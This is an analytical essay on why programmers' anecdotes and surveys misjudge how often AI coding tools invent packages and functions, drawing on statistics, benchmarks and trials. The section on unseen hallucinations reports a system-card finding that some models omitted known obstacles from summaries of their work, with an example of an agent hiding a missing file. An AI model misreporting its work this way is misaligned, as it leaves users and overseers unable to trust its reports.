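If 1,000 clean outputs come from 20 sessions of 50 each and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The outputs then count as about 170, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 1.8%. If the programmer would also notice only half of the hallucinations, the limit rises to about 3.5%. In the extreme case where ρ is 1, the outputs count as only 20, and the limit is 14%.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence* reports a cautious upper limit of 2.6% on how often agents break another rule, which none broke in 456 runs of 114 tasks. That limit is based on the number of tasks. Treating all 456 runs as independent would give 0.66%, which the paper calls optimistic.

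The example assumes that ρ is 0.1. A programmer who has seen no hallucinations cannot test that assumption, because it takes some hallucinations to tell whether they come in clusters. The programmer has to take ρ from other people's data or calculate the limit for several values of ρ.

### Streaks and new versions

Most reports of clean runs come from people who decided to post because their streak had become impressive. At a hallucination rate of 2.34%, the chance that 150 outputs chosen in advance are all clean is 2.9%, but somebody with 1,000 outputs has about a 49% chance of a clean stretch of at least 150. If they post as soon as they reach 150, the rule of three puts the upper limit at 2%, below the true rate. *Bounded Loops* similarly warns against applying the limit for a fixed sample to a log that people check as it grows. A programmer can avoid the problem by choosing the start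 and end of the count beforehand, or by reporting the whole record, including the hallucinations on either side of the streak.

A streak of several months is also likely to span more than one version of the model. If a programmer has had 250 clean outputs from one version and 50 from its successor, the limit for the successor is 5.8%, not the 1% that 300 outputs from a single version would give. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same difficulty with repairs to ordinary software. A repair may introduce a new fault, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the changed program for a long time without a failure. A new model can also introduce faults. Ronacher found that Claude Opus 4.8 invented fields that older Claude models had not.

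The earlier outputs are still some evidence if the versions are similar, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A change in the work can also make past results a poor guide. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a clean history predicts future reliability only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular input switches on. The records might never include that input, and a new user who occasionally sends it would see the software fail each time. A programmer who moves from a popular library to an obscure one may likewise see errors that never appeared before.

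### What the programmer believed beforehand

The rule of three uses nothing except the clean run. A Bayesian analysis also uses a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what somebody believed about the rate before seeing the data. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* hallucinations in *a* + *b* outputs. After *n* clean outputs it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), and the probability that the next output contains a hallucination is

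*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The choice of prior usually makes little difference when there is plenty of data. Winkler and colleagues show that it does matter when the event has never occurred, even among priors designed to express ignorance. After 100 clean outputs, the prior Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely, gives a 95% upper limit of 2.9%, almost the same as the rule of three. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice, gives 1.9%. The limit shrinks towards zero as *a* and *b* do. These priors also put half the probability on rates above 50%, which nobody believes. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that reflects what is known.

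The table shows how four people with different priors would estimate the rate after the same clean runs.

| Belief before the run | Estimate before | After 100 clean outputs | After 1,000 clean outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| About 2.34%, held loosely, Beta(1, 41.7) | 2.34% | 0.70% | 0.10% |
| About 2.34%, held firmly, Beta(10, 417.4) | 2.34% | 1.9% | 0.70% |
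| Practically solved, Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.01% | 0.0099% | 0.0091% |

Two reasonable people can therefore see the same 100 clean outputs and reach estimates that differ by a factor of almost 200. The person who already thought the problem was practically solved has learned almost nothing from the run, and should not present it as the reason for that belief.

Winkler and colleagues warn that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can mislead. A screening programme for rare metabolic disorders had given about 13,000 correct negative results when Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive. Estimating the test's false-alarm rate with the rule of three gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their own prior for that rate gave 5.3%. The supposedly cautious estimate made a real illness look less likely. Someone whose hallucination checker raises its first alarm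 after a long run without any could likewise assume too high a false-alarm rate and dismiss a real hallucination.

### Why ordinary use cannot show that the rate is almost zero

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem in the early 1990s, when aircraft systems had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if an observer starts from a kind of complete ignorance and sees *t* hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next *t* hours will also be free of failures. A 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure would therefore need a billion failure-free hours of testing. Similarly, a programmer who starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and has seen 100 clean outputs of generated code should expect only about a 50% chance that the next 100 will all be clean.

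In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to see a highly reliable system fail in testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a test of one copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take an average of 114 years.

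A strong prior does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so nearly all of the confidence came from something other than the test.

No programmer's experience can establish that hallucinations have gone, however honest and careful that person is. If a programmer fully checks 100 outputs a day, a month without a hallucination is enough to support an upper limit of one hallucination in 1,000 outputs. Supporting a limit of one in 10,000 would take 300 days without one, one in 100,000 would take eight years, and one in a million would take 82 years.

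Few people need such certainty from a coding assistant, since an invented function rarely endangers anybody, and a limit of one in 1,000 may be enough. Coding tools also have so many users that their combined logs could quickly supply three million outputs, whereas aircraft engineers had only a few copies of each system to test. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible, which made doubts about the test oracle (the procedure that decides whether each result is correct) more important. A registry lookup that found no missing packages in three million independent outputs could support a limit of one in a million for package hallucinations. But the lookup cannot detect a false comment about what the code does, so it would set no limit on how often such comments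 occur.

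## Which hallucinations go unseen or unrecorded?

Some hallucinations go unreported because they disappear before the programmer looks, they cause no visible failure, or the programmer sees them and later forgets. People also sometimes report ordinary bugs, or functions that really exist, as hallucinations.

### What the agent's user never sees

If Ptacek is right that agents correct invented functions before users notice, a programmer who reads only the finished code and the agent's final summary will rarely learn of these errors.

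Those summaries can leave out problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to the card's overview, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The difference appeared in two tests, in which an obstacle could be something like a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

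When an agent leaves an obstacle out of its summary, it may also hide a hallucination. For example, an agent might invent the path to a settings file, find nothing there and use default settings instead. If its summary doesn't mention the missing file, the user won't learn that the model invented the path or that the program is running on the wrong settings. Not every omitted obstacle involves a hallucination, since the user may have asked the agent to update a file that somebody had deleted. OpenAI's tests don't measure how often omissions hide hallucinations, but they are a good reason not to treat a summary that mentions no problems as evidence that nothing went wrong.

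### Hallucinations that cause no error

Some hallucinations go unnoticed because nobody has run the code that contains them. Python looks up a function's name only when the program reaches the line that calls it. If a model's code for handling declined payments calls a nonexistent function, the program works until a bank declines a card. By then the programmer may not remember whether a person or a model wrote the line. Compilers for languages such as Rust and Java check the names throughout a program before it runs, so this delay mostly affects languages like Python and JavaScript.

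In other cases, the name belongs to a real package that does something else. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends installing `tabula` to extract tables from PDF files. The right package is `tabula-py`, but the install command succeeds because PyPI also has a package called `tabula`, which formats tables as plain text and had its last release in November 2012. The program will probably fail later, when it calls a PDF function that the old package lacks, and the error message will then name the function and not the package. Similarly, `haystack` on PyPI searches a running program's memory for data structures, while developers who want the framework for building applications on language models need `haystack-ai`.

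A person who looks up the package can often spot the mistake. A model recommended pywFM for reading oscilloscope files, but the package's PyPI page, *pywFM 0.12.3*, has tags such as "factorization" and "machines", which have nothing to do with oscilloscopes. A quick web search can be misleading, though. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) found that 8.7% of the Python package names that models invented were names of real JavaScript packages on npm, according to a summary by Socket, a software security company. A programmer who searches for one of these names will find a real package that Python can't use.

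A collision can also arise when someone publishes a package under a name that models already invent. The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models often recommended `pip install huggingface-cli`, although no such package existed, and published a harmless one under that name. Willison (2024), in *1st April 2024*, reports that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. According to the AI Incident Database, one of Alibaba's projects soon included the same command in its installation instructions. Once the package existed, the command no longer failed, so people who ran it had no error to report. The downloads do not show how many people followed a model's advice, since automated systems also download packages. `huggingface-cli` is also a real command that comes with another package, so a person could make the same mistake without AI.

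Measurements that rely on registries also miss collisions. Churilov counts a name as hallucinated only if no package had that name when the model generated it, so a recommendation to install `tabula` for PDF files would not raise the rate. This rule also excludes some of the most worrying names the models suggested, including thirteen npm names whose malicious packages npm had replaced with placeholders.

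Finally, code can run normally while its comments or explanation are false. One prompt in the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues falsely assumed that a processor core can write 64 bytes in a single step that all other cores see at once, and asked for code that relied on this. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss 120B invented a quotation from an Intel manual guaranteeing it, and built a data buffer on that guarantee. Such a buffer could work in every test and fail only when two cores happen to use the same data at the same moment. In other cases, the model wrote ordinary code using real packages and attached an invented name to it, so running the code would never expose the hallucination.

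### From 1,000 hallucinations to three reports

An invented example shows how these losses combine. Suppose that models emit 1,000 hallucinations across many projects, with the following results.

| What happens to the hallucination | Cases | Noticed by a programmer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent corrects it during the task | 850 | 10 |
| It stays in code that nobody runs | 40 | 0 |
| It installs an unrelated package | 10 | 2 |
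| The code runs, but a comment or explanation is false | 60 | 5 |
| The code fails when the programmer runs it | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 57 |

Programmers fix most of the 57 hallucinations they notice and forget about them. If they mention one in 19 to anyone else, the 1,000 hallucinations lead to three reports.

If a new version of the agent also corrects 36 of the 40 cases that used to fail in front of the programmer, the model still emits 1,000 hallucinations, and the number that survive falls by about a quarter, from 150 to 114. But programmers notice only 21 and mention about one. Anyone following the discussion would see reports fall by almost two-thirds and might conclude that models had nearly stopped hallucinating.

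The real proportions could be very different. The example shows only that the number of reports can change much more than the number of surviving hallucinations, and can change even when the number of emitted hallucinations stays the same.

### People find less when they expect less

A hallucination that doesn't cause an error comes to light only if somebody checks the output. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this as a search. If a draft contains a defect that takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

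1 − e^(−*V*/κ).

If κ is five minutes, a programmer finds the defect 33% of the time with two minutes of checking and 86% of the time with ten.

Checking also takes time, so it is not always worthwhile. Let *R* be the number of minutes it takes to repair a defect found during checking, and *c* the number of minutes it costs somebody later if nobody finds it. In Lijo's model, checking saves time overall only if the share of drafts with a defect is above

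κ / (*c* − *R*).

In Lijo's example, κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%. A worker who knows the model's error rate and minimises total time does not check drafts at all if that rate is below the threshold. If it is above the threshold, the worker checks just long enough to leave defects in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the model's error rate is 2% or 20%.

A worker can therefore report that defects have disappeared when almost as many get through as before. Suppose that a model improves and the share of its drafts with a defect falls from 5% to 0.8%. Before the improvement, the worker finds defects in about 4.2% of drafts and misses them in 0.85%. Afterwards, the worker stops checking, finds none and misses all 0.8%.

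The model assumes that a draft contains at most one important defect and that the worker knows how often the AI is wrong. It leaves out errors that stop the program because a function doesn't exist, since the programmer will discover those without looking. It is most relevant to collisions and false explanations.

Lijo tested part of the model with an AI reviewer that checked short business documents against company filings. When given the true error rate, the reviewer tended to check either everything or nothing, and switched near the point where checking became worthwhile. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each document and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of documents, up from none.

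AI reviewers may not behave like people, but Lijo also cites an experiment in which human consultants worked on a task chosen to be just beyond the AI's abilities. Those who used the AI finished faster than those who did not, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. They may have trusted the AI too much or, as Lijo points out, had little reason to check carefully in an experiment.

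If programmers respond in the same way, those who believe hallucinations have gone will check less and therefore find fewer, which partly sustains their belief. A model can also give them false reasons not to check. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate in the study by Dasu and colleagues, but when they asked it how to use `@secure-io/sanitize`, an npm package that does not exist, it described the package as a library from Microsoft.

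### What people remember afterwards

Even somebody who notices a hallucination may not remember it months later. The best-known evidence about programmers' impressions of AI is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, most developers used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

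Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that AI had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. If a task would take an hour without AI, they would think it had taken about 48 minutes with AI when it had taken about 71.

The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it does not show that today's tools slow anyone down. In a late-2025 follow-up by METR, which Lijo discusses, nine returning developers took 18% less time with AI. Lijo also found that the original trial's data support a slowdown of either 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages the tasks, and that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of them. So a developer who remembered AI being useful on a particular task could have been right.

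The trial is also only indirect evidence of how well developers remember hallucinations. To judge whether AI saved time, a developer has to imagine how long the task would have taken without it. Remembering an invented function requires no such comparison, so people may be better at it. But the trial does show that experienced developers can finish months of work with the wrong impression of whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

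The 19% figure also relies on the developers' own records. They wrote down how long they had spent on each task, and the researchers compared the times with and without AI. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of 143 hours of work, about 29% of the total, to see how the developers had spent their time. The developers' own records therefore contradicted their mistaken overall impression. This suggests that a programmer who writes down each hallucination on the day it happens is likely to give a better account than one who tries to recall the last few months.

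### The comparison with drug side effects

Medical researchers have measured how many side effects voluntary reports miss. Doctors can report suspected side effects to national or local authorities, and researchers can compare those reports with intensive data collection on the same kinds of patients. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the side effects that researchers found had never reached the reporting system.

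At that rate, the true number of side effects is about 17 times the number of reports. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98% unreported, which corresponds to about 6 to 50 times the number of reports. So even in medicine, nobody can multiply the reports by a standard factor to get the true number. Serious side effects were not always reported more often. In five studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was still 95% for the serious ones.

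Programmers' attitudes may affect which hallucinations they report. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates an earlier review that found a strong link between under-reporting and what health professionals know and believe. Similarly, a programmer who thinks everyone knows that models invent functions has little reason to post another example, and one who thinks the problem is solved may dismiss a case as a fluke.

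Hazell and Shakir's 94% figure does not apply to code hallucinations, because their estimate depends on a second, more thorough count, and a collection of forum posts has none. A side effect can injure a patient, whereas a programmer can often correct an invented function within a minute, which suggests that programmers report an even smaller share. But a funny or alarming screenshot can spread across several websites and look like many cases. Feedback buttons in coding tools avoid that problem, but users press them only if they notice a mistake and think it is worth reporting.

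### Things that people wrongly call hallucinations

Some reports describe things that the model did not invent. One programmer complained in 2025 that Claude 3.5 kept writing code for version 8 of TensorRT, a library for running AI models, even when given the documentation for version 10. Code like that fails, but its functions may exist in the older version. A programmer could also look up a new function in old documentation and wrongly conclude that the model made it up. Deleted packages seem to cause much less confusion than changed functions might. Socket reports that they account for 0.17% of the names counted as invented in the study by Spracklen and colleagues.

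Python's naming rules are a bigger problem, because a package can have one name for installation and another for import. Programmers install `Pillow` but write `import PIL`, and install `opencv-python` but write `import cv2`. Anyone who looks up the import name in the registry may mistake it for a hallucination.

Researchers have made this mistake as well. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted 1,394 mentions of invented packages by Claude Haiku 4.5, while the corrected version counts 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 189 were correct import names of real packages, and another 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model named them. The remaining count may still include some false alarms. Four of the npm names still in the study, including `@ember/service`, are valid imports in the web framework Ember, though nobody can install them separately. These four make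 up 148 of the 209 mentions of npm names that all five models in the study invented.

The problem can affect a study's main finding. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector that checks whether a package exists on PyPI and whether its registry entry looks suspicious. It flagged 179 package references, half of them to packages that exist. They interpret the references to existing packages as evidence that models often recommend unrelated or low-quality lookalikes. Schipper took `tabula` and `haystack` from their list.

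But the detector also collects names from import statements, and it corrects import names only when PyPI has no package of that name. PyPI has an old package called `pil`, so the detector can flag the correct line `import PIL`. That name accounts for 36 of the 90 flags on existing packages. Five other flagged names (`faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`) are also correct import names and account for another 18. Up to 54 of the 90 flags may therefore be on correct code. Collisions with real packages happen, as `pywfm` shows, but this study is weak evidence that they are common.

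A detector can also misidentify the package names in a model's answer. An early version of the detector mistook ordinary words such as "github" for packages, and it flagged "and" when a volunteer typed a request to install "requests, flask and pandas". With that version, code from the small model Llama 3.1 8B still contained flagged names after a retry on 79% of prompts. After the researchers fixed how the detector found and matched names, the figure was 30% on an overlapping set of prompts. When Schipper checked the packages that his agents had tried to install in August 2026, the only one missing from the registries was a program he had written and never published.

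Careful reviewers can disagree about functions too. Dasu and colleagues labelled 138 responses by hand, and an AI judge agreed with them on 94%. Most of the disagreements were over responses in which the model had invented a function for a real package.

Mislabelling matters more as real hallucinations become rarer. In another invented example, a programmer has 10,000 outputs, 300 of which contain ordinary bugs, and mistakes one in 30 of those bugs for a hallucination. That produces ten false reports. If 2.34% of the outputs contain a real hallucination and the programmer notices half of them, there are also 117 true reports, and only 8% of all reports are false. If the real rate falls to 0.1%, there are only five true reports, and two-thirds of all reports are false. The programmer would then report hallucinations in 0.15% of outputs, which is higher than the true rate despite missing half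 of the real ones.

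## Why do programmers using similar tools report different rates?

Two programmers who use the same model and check its output equally carefully can still see hallucinations at very different rates, because they ask it for different things. Forum reports also come only from people who choose to post, and their experiences may be unusual.

### Requests that almost guarantee a hallucination

Dasu and colleagues measured how much the hallucination rate depends on the request. They wrote 270 requests that nobody could satisfy as written. Many named a package, function or compiler option that does not exist. Others asked for the impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream of any length using a fixed amount of memory. The rest included misspelled names of real packages and classic problems altered so that the textbook answer would be wrong. As controls, they made 91 solvable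 requests by changing unsatisfiable ones as little as possible, for example by replacing an invented Rust package with a real one that does the same job.

Seventeen open-weight models, ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, each responded once to all 361 requests, for a total of 6,137 responses. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the responses, using a note on why each unsatisfiable request could not be met.

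| Type of request | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Correctly spelled but fictional npm package | 94% |
| Fictional Rust package | 87% |
| Fictional Java function or class | 33% |
| Misspelled name of a real package | 14% |
| Classic problem with a twist | 5% |
| All 270 unsatisfiable requests | 54% |
| Solvable controls | 5% |

The models pointed out the problem in 31% of their responses to the unsatisfiable requests, and in the remaining 15% they gave a sound answer anyway, for example by correcting a typo. They wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to the controls, so general caution doesn't explain their refusals. Models usually catch a misspelling because it looks wrong, but a fictional name such as `express-fastrouter` looks just like a real package name.

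Wording mattered too. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests that began "For our internal docs", compared with about 43% of those phrased as a casual question or as coming from a learner, a gap of 21 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 34). Each request had only one wording, so some of the gap could be due to the requests themselves, although the wordings ranked in the same order after the researchers adjusted for the type of request. They suspect that a tool that turns issue-tracker tickets into prompts is riskier than a chat window where a person asks a question. If so, two colleagues who misremember the same package name could get different results because one asks about it and the other writes a ticket.

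The request explained 34% of the variation in whether a response contained a hallucination, and the model explained 15%. Of the 270 unsatisfiable requests, 33 led at least 16 of the 17 models to hallucinate, and ten led none to. So when two programmers report different hallucination rates, comparing their prompts may be more useful than comparing their models. But these percentages depend on what the researchers chose to test. If they had tested only requests for fictional npm packages, the results would have varied much less from request to request.

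Upgrading to a larger model can also help one programmer much more than another. On theoretically impossible requests, the hallucination rate was 84% for the smallest models and 32% for the largest. On fictional npm and Rust packages, it fell only from 100% to 85%. The smaller models ran in a compressed form, which may have made them somewhat worse. Someone who asks for difficult algorithms might notice a big improvement, while someone who often misremembers package names would notice little.

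The type of work also affects which hallucinations a programmer notices. Across the whole benchmark, 47% of hallucinations involved code that would fail when the programmer tried to install, import or call something. Another 43% consisted only of false claims, and the code would still run. Most of the rest contained no code. When requests named something fictional, 77% of hallucinations involved code that would fail, but when requests were theoretically impossible, 80% involved code that would run. A programmer who mainly asks for algorithms could therefore receive many hallucinations but notice and report only a few of them.

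These rates come from requests designed to provoke hallucinations in open-weight models, so they don't measure how often hallucinations occur in everyday use. The 54% also depends on how many requests of each type the researchers wrote, because the rates differ by type. Averaging their results over the 17 models gives about 72% for fictional names, 52% for theoretical impossibilities and 17% for the remaining group, which includes the typos and altered problems.

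The controls are closer to ordinary work, but their 5% hallucination rate is also an average across models with very different rates. CodeLlama 7B, a model from 2023, hallucinated on 16% of the controls, while four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, hallucinated on none. A true rate of up to about 3% would still be compatible with no hallucinations on 91 controls. MiniMax-M3's rate was 9%, mostly because it reached its output limit on eight controls without answering, which the benchmark counts as a hallucination.

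### Languages, libraries and small samples

Programmers who use different languages may also see different rates, but this is hard to measure. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, on 2,794 Rust coding tasks taken from Stack Overflow questions, functions in GitHub projects and descriptions of popular crates, which is Rust's word for packages. The researchers extracted 48,494 crate mentions and flagged 22% as nonexistent, with rates ranging from 16% for Gemini to 27% for Claude.

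Each program contained about three mentions, so if these were independent, roughly half of all programs would contain a name flagged as an invented crate. But about 45% of the flagged mentions are names of real modules, which are parts of a crate and often belong to Rust's standard library. The paper's explanation is that the models mistook modules for crates, but the detector may have flagged correct code. A correct program can import `std::thread` and then call `thread::spawn`, which has the same form as `tokio::spawn`, the paper's own example of a crate mention.

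Other flagged names look suspicious too. Five of the ten most common are real Rust types with an extra "t" in front, such as `tu32` and `thashset`, and the "t" may be left over from `\t`, the usual code for a tab. Another, `myenum`, looks like a type the program defined itself. If all the flagged modules were in correct code, removing them would lower the rate from 22% to about 13%, and the true rate could be well below that.

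A faulty detector might also explain why the rate barely changed with model size or temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The paper suggests that models have seen too little Rust in training for a larger size to help much. But if the detector flags ordinary Rust syntax, it would find similar rates in all the models because they all write that syntax. The study is therefore weak evidence that Rust programmers see more invented packages than others do.

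*RubberDuckBench* has the opposite problem, with careful grading but very few questions. Its 15 questions come from real code reviews, five each for Java, Python and C++. The researchers spent an average of 12 hours writing the marking scheme for each question. The 20 models scored an average of 67% on Java, 63% on C++ and 50% on Python, and 19 of them scored lower on Python than overall.

Nineteen of the 20 models scored worse on Python, but they all answered the same five Python questions, and a couple of unusually hard ones could have lowered every model's score. Testing more models on these questions wouldn't show whether other Python questions are equally hard. The models also scored better on questions about how libraries behave (64%) than on those about the project's own code (55%), but there were only five of the first type and four of the second. These scores measure the overall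 quality of the answers, and answers lost points for omissions as well as hallucinations.

Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. Grok 4 hallucinated on six of the 15 questions and OpenAI's o3 on ten. If the questions are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are 16% to 68% for Grok 4 and 38% to 88% for o3. A standard test suggests that two models with the same true rate would show a gap at least this large about 27% of the time. A programmer who tries two assistants on 15 questions each could easily prefer one because of chance.

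### Two programmers with the same model

An invented example shows how much the choice of libraries could matter. Suppose that a model hallucinates in 0.1% of outputs that use popular, stable libraries and in 5% of outputs that use rare or recently changed ones. One programmer uses popular libraries for 95% of outputs, and another uses them for only 20%. Their overall rates are

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.35%

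and

0.20 × 0.1% + 0.80 × 5% ≈ 4.0%.

The second programmer's rate is almost twelve times the first's. In 200 outputs, the first has about a 50% chance of seeing no hallucinations, while the second should expect about eight and has a 0.03% chance of seeing none. They could disagree about whether the model hallucinates even if both report their experience accurately.

Averaging many such reports does not give the rate for all programmers. Suppose 90,000 programmers mostly use popular libraries, like the first, and 10,000 mostly use rare ones, like the second. If every programmer gets the same number of outputs, the true average rate is 0.71%. Suppose also that 5% of the popular-library programmers volunteer their rates, along with 20% of the rare-library programmers, who have more to complain about. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other two rows show what could happen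 a year later.

| Situation | Popular-library volunteers | Rare-library volunteers | Average of the reports | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4,500 | 2,000 | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| The model's rates halve, and most popular-library volunteers lose interest | 450 | 2,000 | 1.7% | 0.36% |
| The model stays the same, but most rare-library programmers quit | 4,500 | 200 | 0.50% | 0.39% |

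In the second row, the model hallucinates half as often for everyone, yet the reported average has gone up. Nine in ten of the popular-library volunteers no longer post, so rare-library programmers now dominate the reports. In the third row, nine in ten of the rare-library programmers have stopped using the assistant. The reported average falls by two-thirds even though the model has not improved. The true average also falls, but only because fewer outputs use rare libraries.

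These volunteers all know their exact rates and report them honestly. Real programmers miss some hallucinations, forget others and mistake ordinary bugs for hallucinations, so their reports would be even harder to interpret.

### Who gives up and who posts

When people quit after a bad start, opinion can look divided even if everyone uses the same assistant for the same work. Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant that hallucinates in 5% of its outputs, and each person either gives up at the first hallucination or becomes a regular user after 20 outputs without one. By luck alone, about 640 people will give up, and the other 360 will become regular users who haven't yet seen a hallucination.

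Averaging the personal rates of all 1,000 people would give about 15%, three times the true rate, because someone whose second output contained a hallucination would have a rate of 50%. Dividing total hallucinations by total outputs would give the correct 5%, but people rarely say how many outputs they had before giving up.

In the Hacker News (2025) discussion of minimaxir's post, a programmer at a startup said they had given up on coding agents because the agents got stuck or damaged existing code, and they had no time to see whether better prompts, written rules or other models would help. Another user, who had much better results, couldn't work out why people's experiences differed so much and doubted that the critics were simply lying.

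One reply suggested that people at both extremes talk the most, while those who find an assistant moderately useful get on with their work. The user who had asked the question agreed that this was probably a large part of the explanation. They had recently moved from strong opposition to the middle, but stayed relatively quiet because it was hard to say anything that wasn't purely negative in their circles. In other communities, the pressure may be to speak positively.

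Some of the opinions were also out of date. The same user saw a post claiming that ChatGPT couldn't search the web, just after watching it do so. Someone else pointed out that the search feature had come out only the previous November, so the claim would have been right not long before. Somebody who gave up on an assistant in 2024 may still be describing its mistakes in 2026. Enthusiasts who keep trying new versions are more likely to have recent experience, but also more likely to have had good results in the past.

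### Selection inside an experiment

Randomised experiments can have a similar problem. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up to its trial of how AI affects developers' speed, with ten developers from the original trial and 47 new ones. As before, the developers submitted their own tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones allowed AI. By then, many developers didn't want to risk having to work without AI. An increasing number declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were not submitting some tasks.

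One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR said to do without AI. METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited.

The raw results suggest that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both 95% intervals include no effect. METR thinks these figures probably understate how much AI helps, because the tasks that developers held back were often those on which they expected it to help most. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, but it doesn't show how AI would have affected the others.

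METR was measuring time, but a hallucination count based on the same tasks could also be wrong. If hallucinations are rarer in the work that people most want to give to AI, the count would be too high. A study that only counts hallucinations never needs to stop people from using AI, so they would have less reason to hold tasks back. METR is also considering fixed tasks that developers can't choose. The researchers would then decide the mix of tasks, which could affect the result, just as Dasu and colleagues' choice of requests shaped their 54%.

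### What surveys add

Surveys can reach people who would never post about a hallucination, and they ask everyone the same questions. The 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey had 7,258 respondents, according to the announcement quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026). Greif, who runs the survey, says in the talk *The State of AI for Web Development* (2026) that "hallucinations and inaccuracies" were the top pain point. Hallucinations and code quality were also the main concerns in TokyoDev's *AI Usage* (2025).

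*The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (Amplify Partners, 2026) says that 61% of surveyed people who work with AI said hallucinations were where agents failed or frustrated them most. The survey had 1,048 respondents (Yaron, 2026, *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*), so the complaints are unlikely to come from only a few vocal forum users.

They are weaker evidence that models still invent packages and functions. "Inaccuracies" could include ordinary bugs and false answers to factual questions, and many respondents in Amplify's survey may have been thinking of agents that don't write code. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey has similar limits, though it was much larger, with over 49,000 respondents according to the company's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 66% had encountered solutions that were "almost right, but not quite"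 and that 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, while 33% trusted it. The error in an almost-right solution could be a call to a function that doesn't exist, but it could also be a wrong condition in code that calls only real functions.

A problem can also rank as the top pain point without being frequent. Bos and Tolinski (2026) point out on their podcast, in *54% AI-Generated and Climbing*, that respondents to the web developers' survey were slightly happier with AI in 2026 than in 2025, rating it 3.4 out of 5 instead of 3.3. Hallucinations could have become rarer and remained the top complaint if other complaints became even rarer, or if each hallucination now wasted more time.

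Even a perfect random survey would measure how many people had seen a hallucination, not how many outputs contained one. In the invented example of 100,000 programmers, an average of 0.71% of outputs contained a hallucination in the first year. If each programmer had 200 outputs and noticed every hallucination, 55% would truthfully say they had seen at least one. After the model's rates halved, 36% would still say so.

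Trends are hard to read because the survey questions change, and people are much more likely to tick a listed answer than to think of it themselves. Greif's results seem to show a huge rise in complaints about hallucinations, but he explains that the previous survey did not list them as an option. They were still among the biggest pain points in that survey, according to WeAreDevelopers' *The State of WebDev AI 2025 Results* (2025), perhaps because respondents wrote them in. Bos and Tolinski suspect that something similar explains why the share of respondents using AI for code review and assistance rose from 8% to 68% in a year.

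Stack Overflow has changed its questions too. It asked about AI tools "in your development process" until 2025, and about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" in 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). It also stopped asking respondents whether they were professional developers, so comparing the years requires a different definition of a professional developer.

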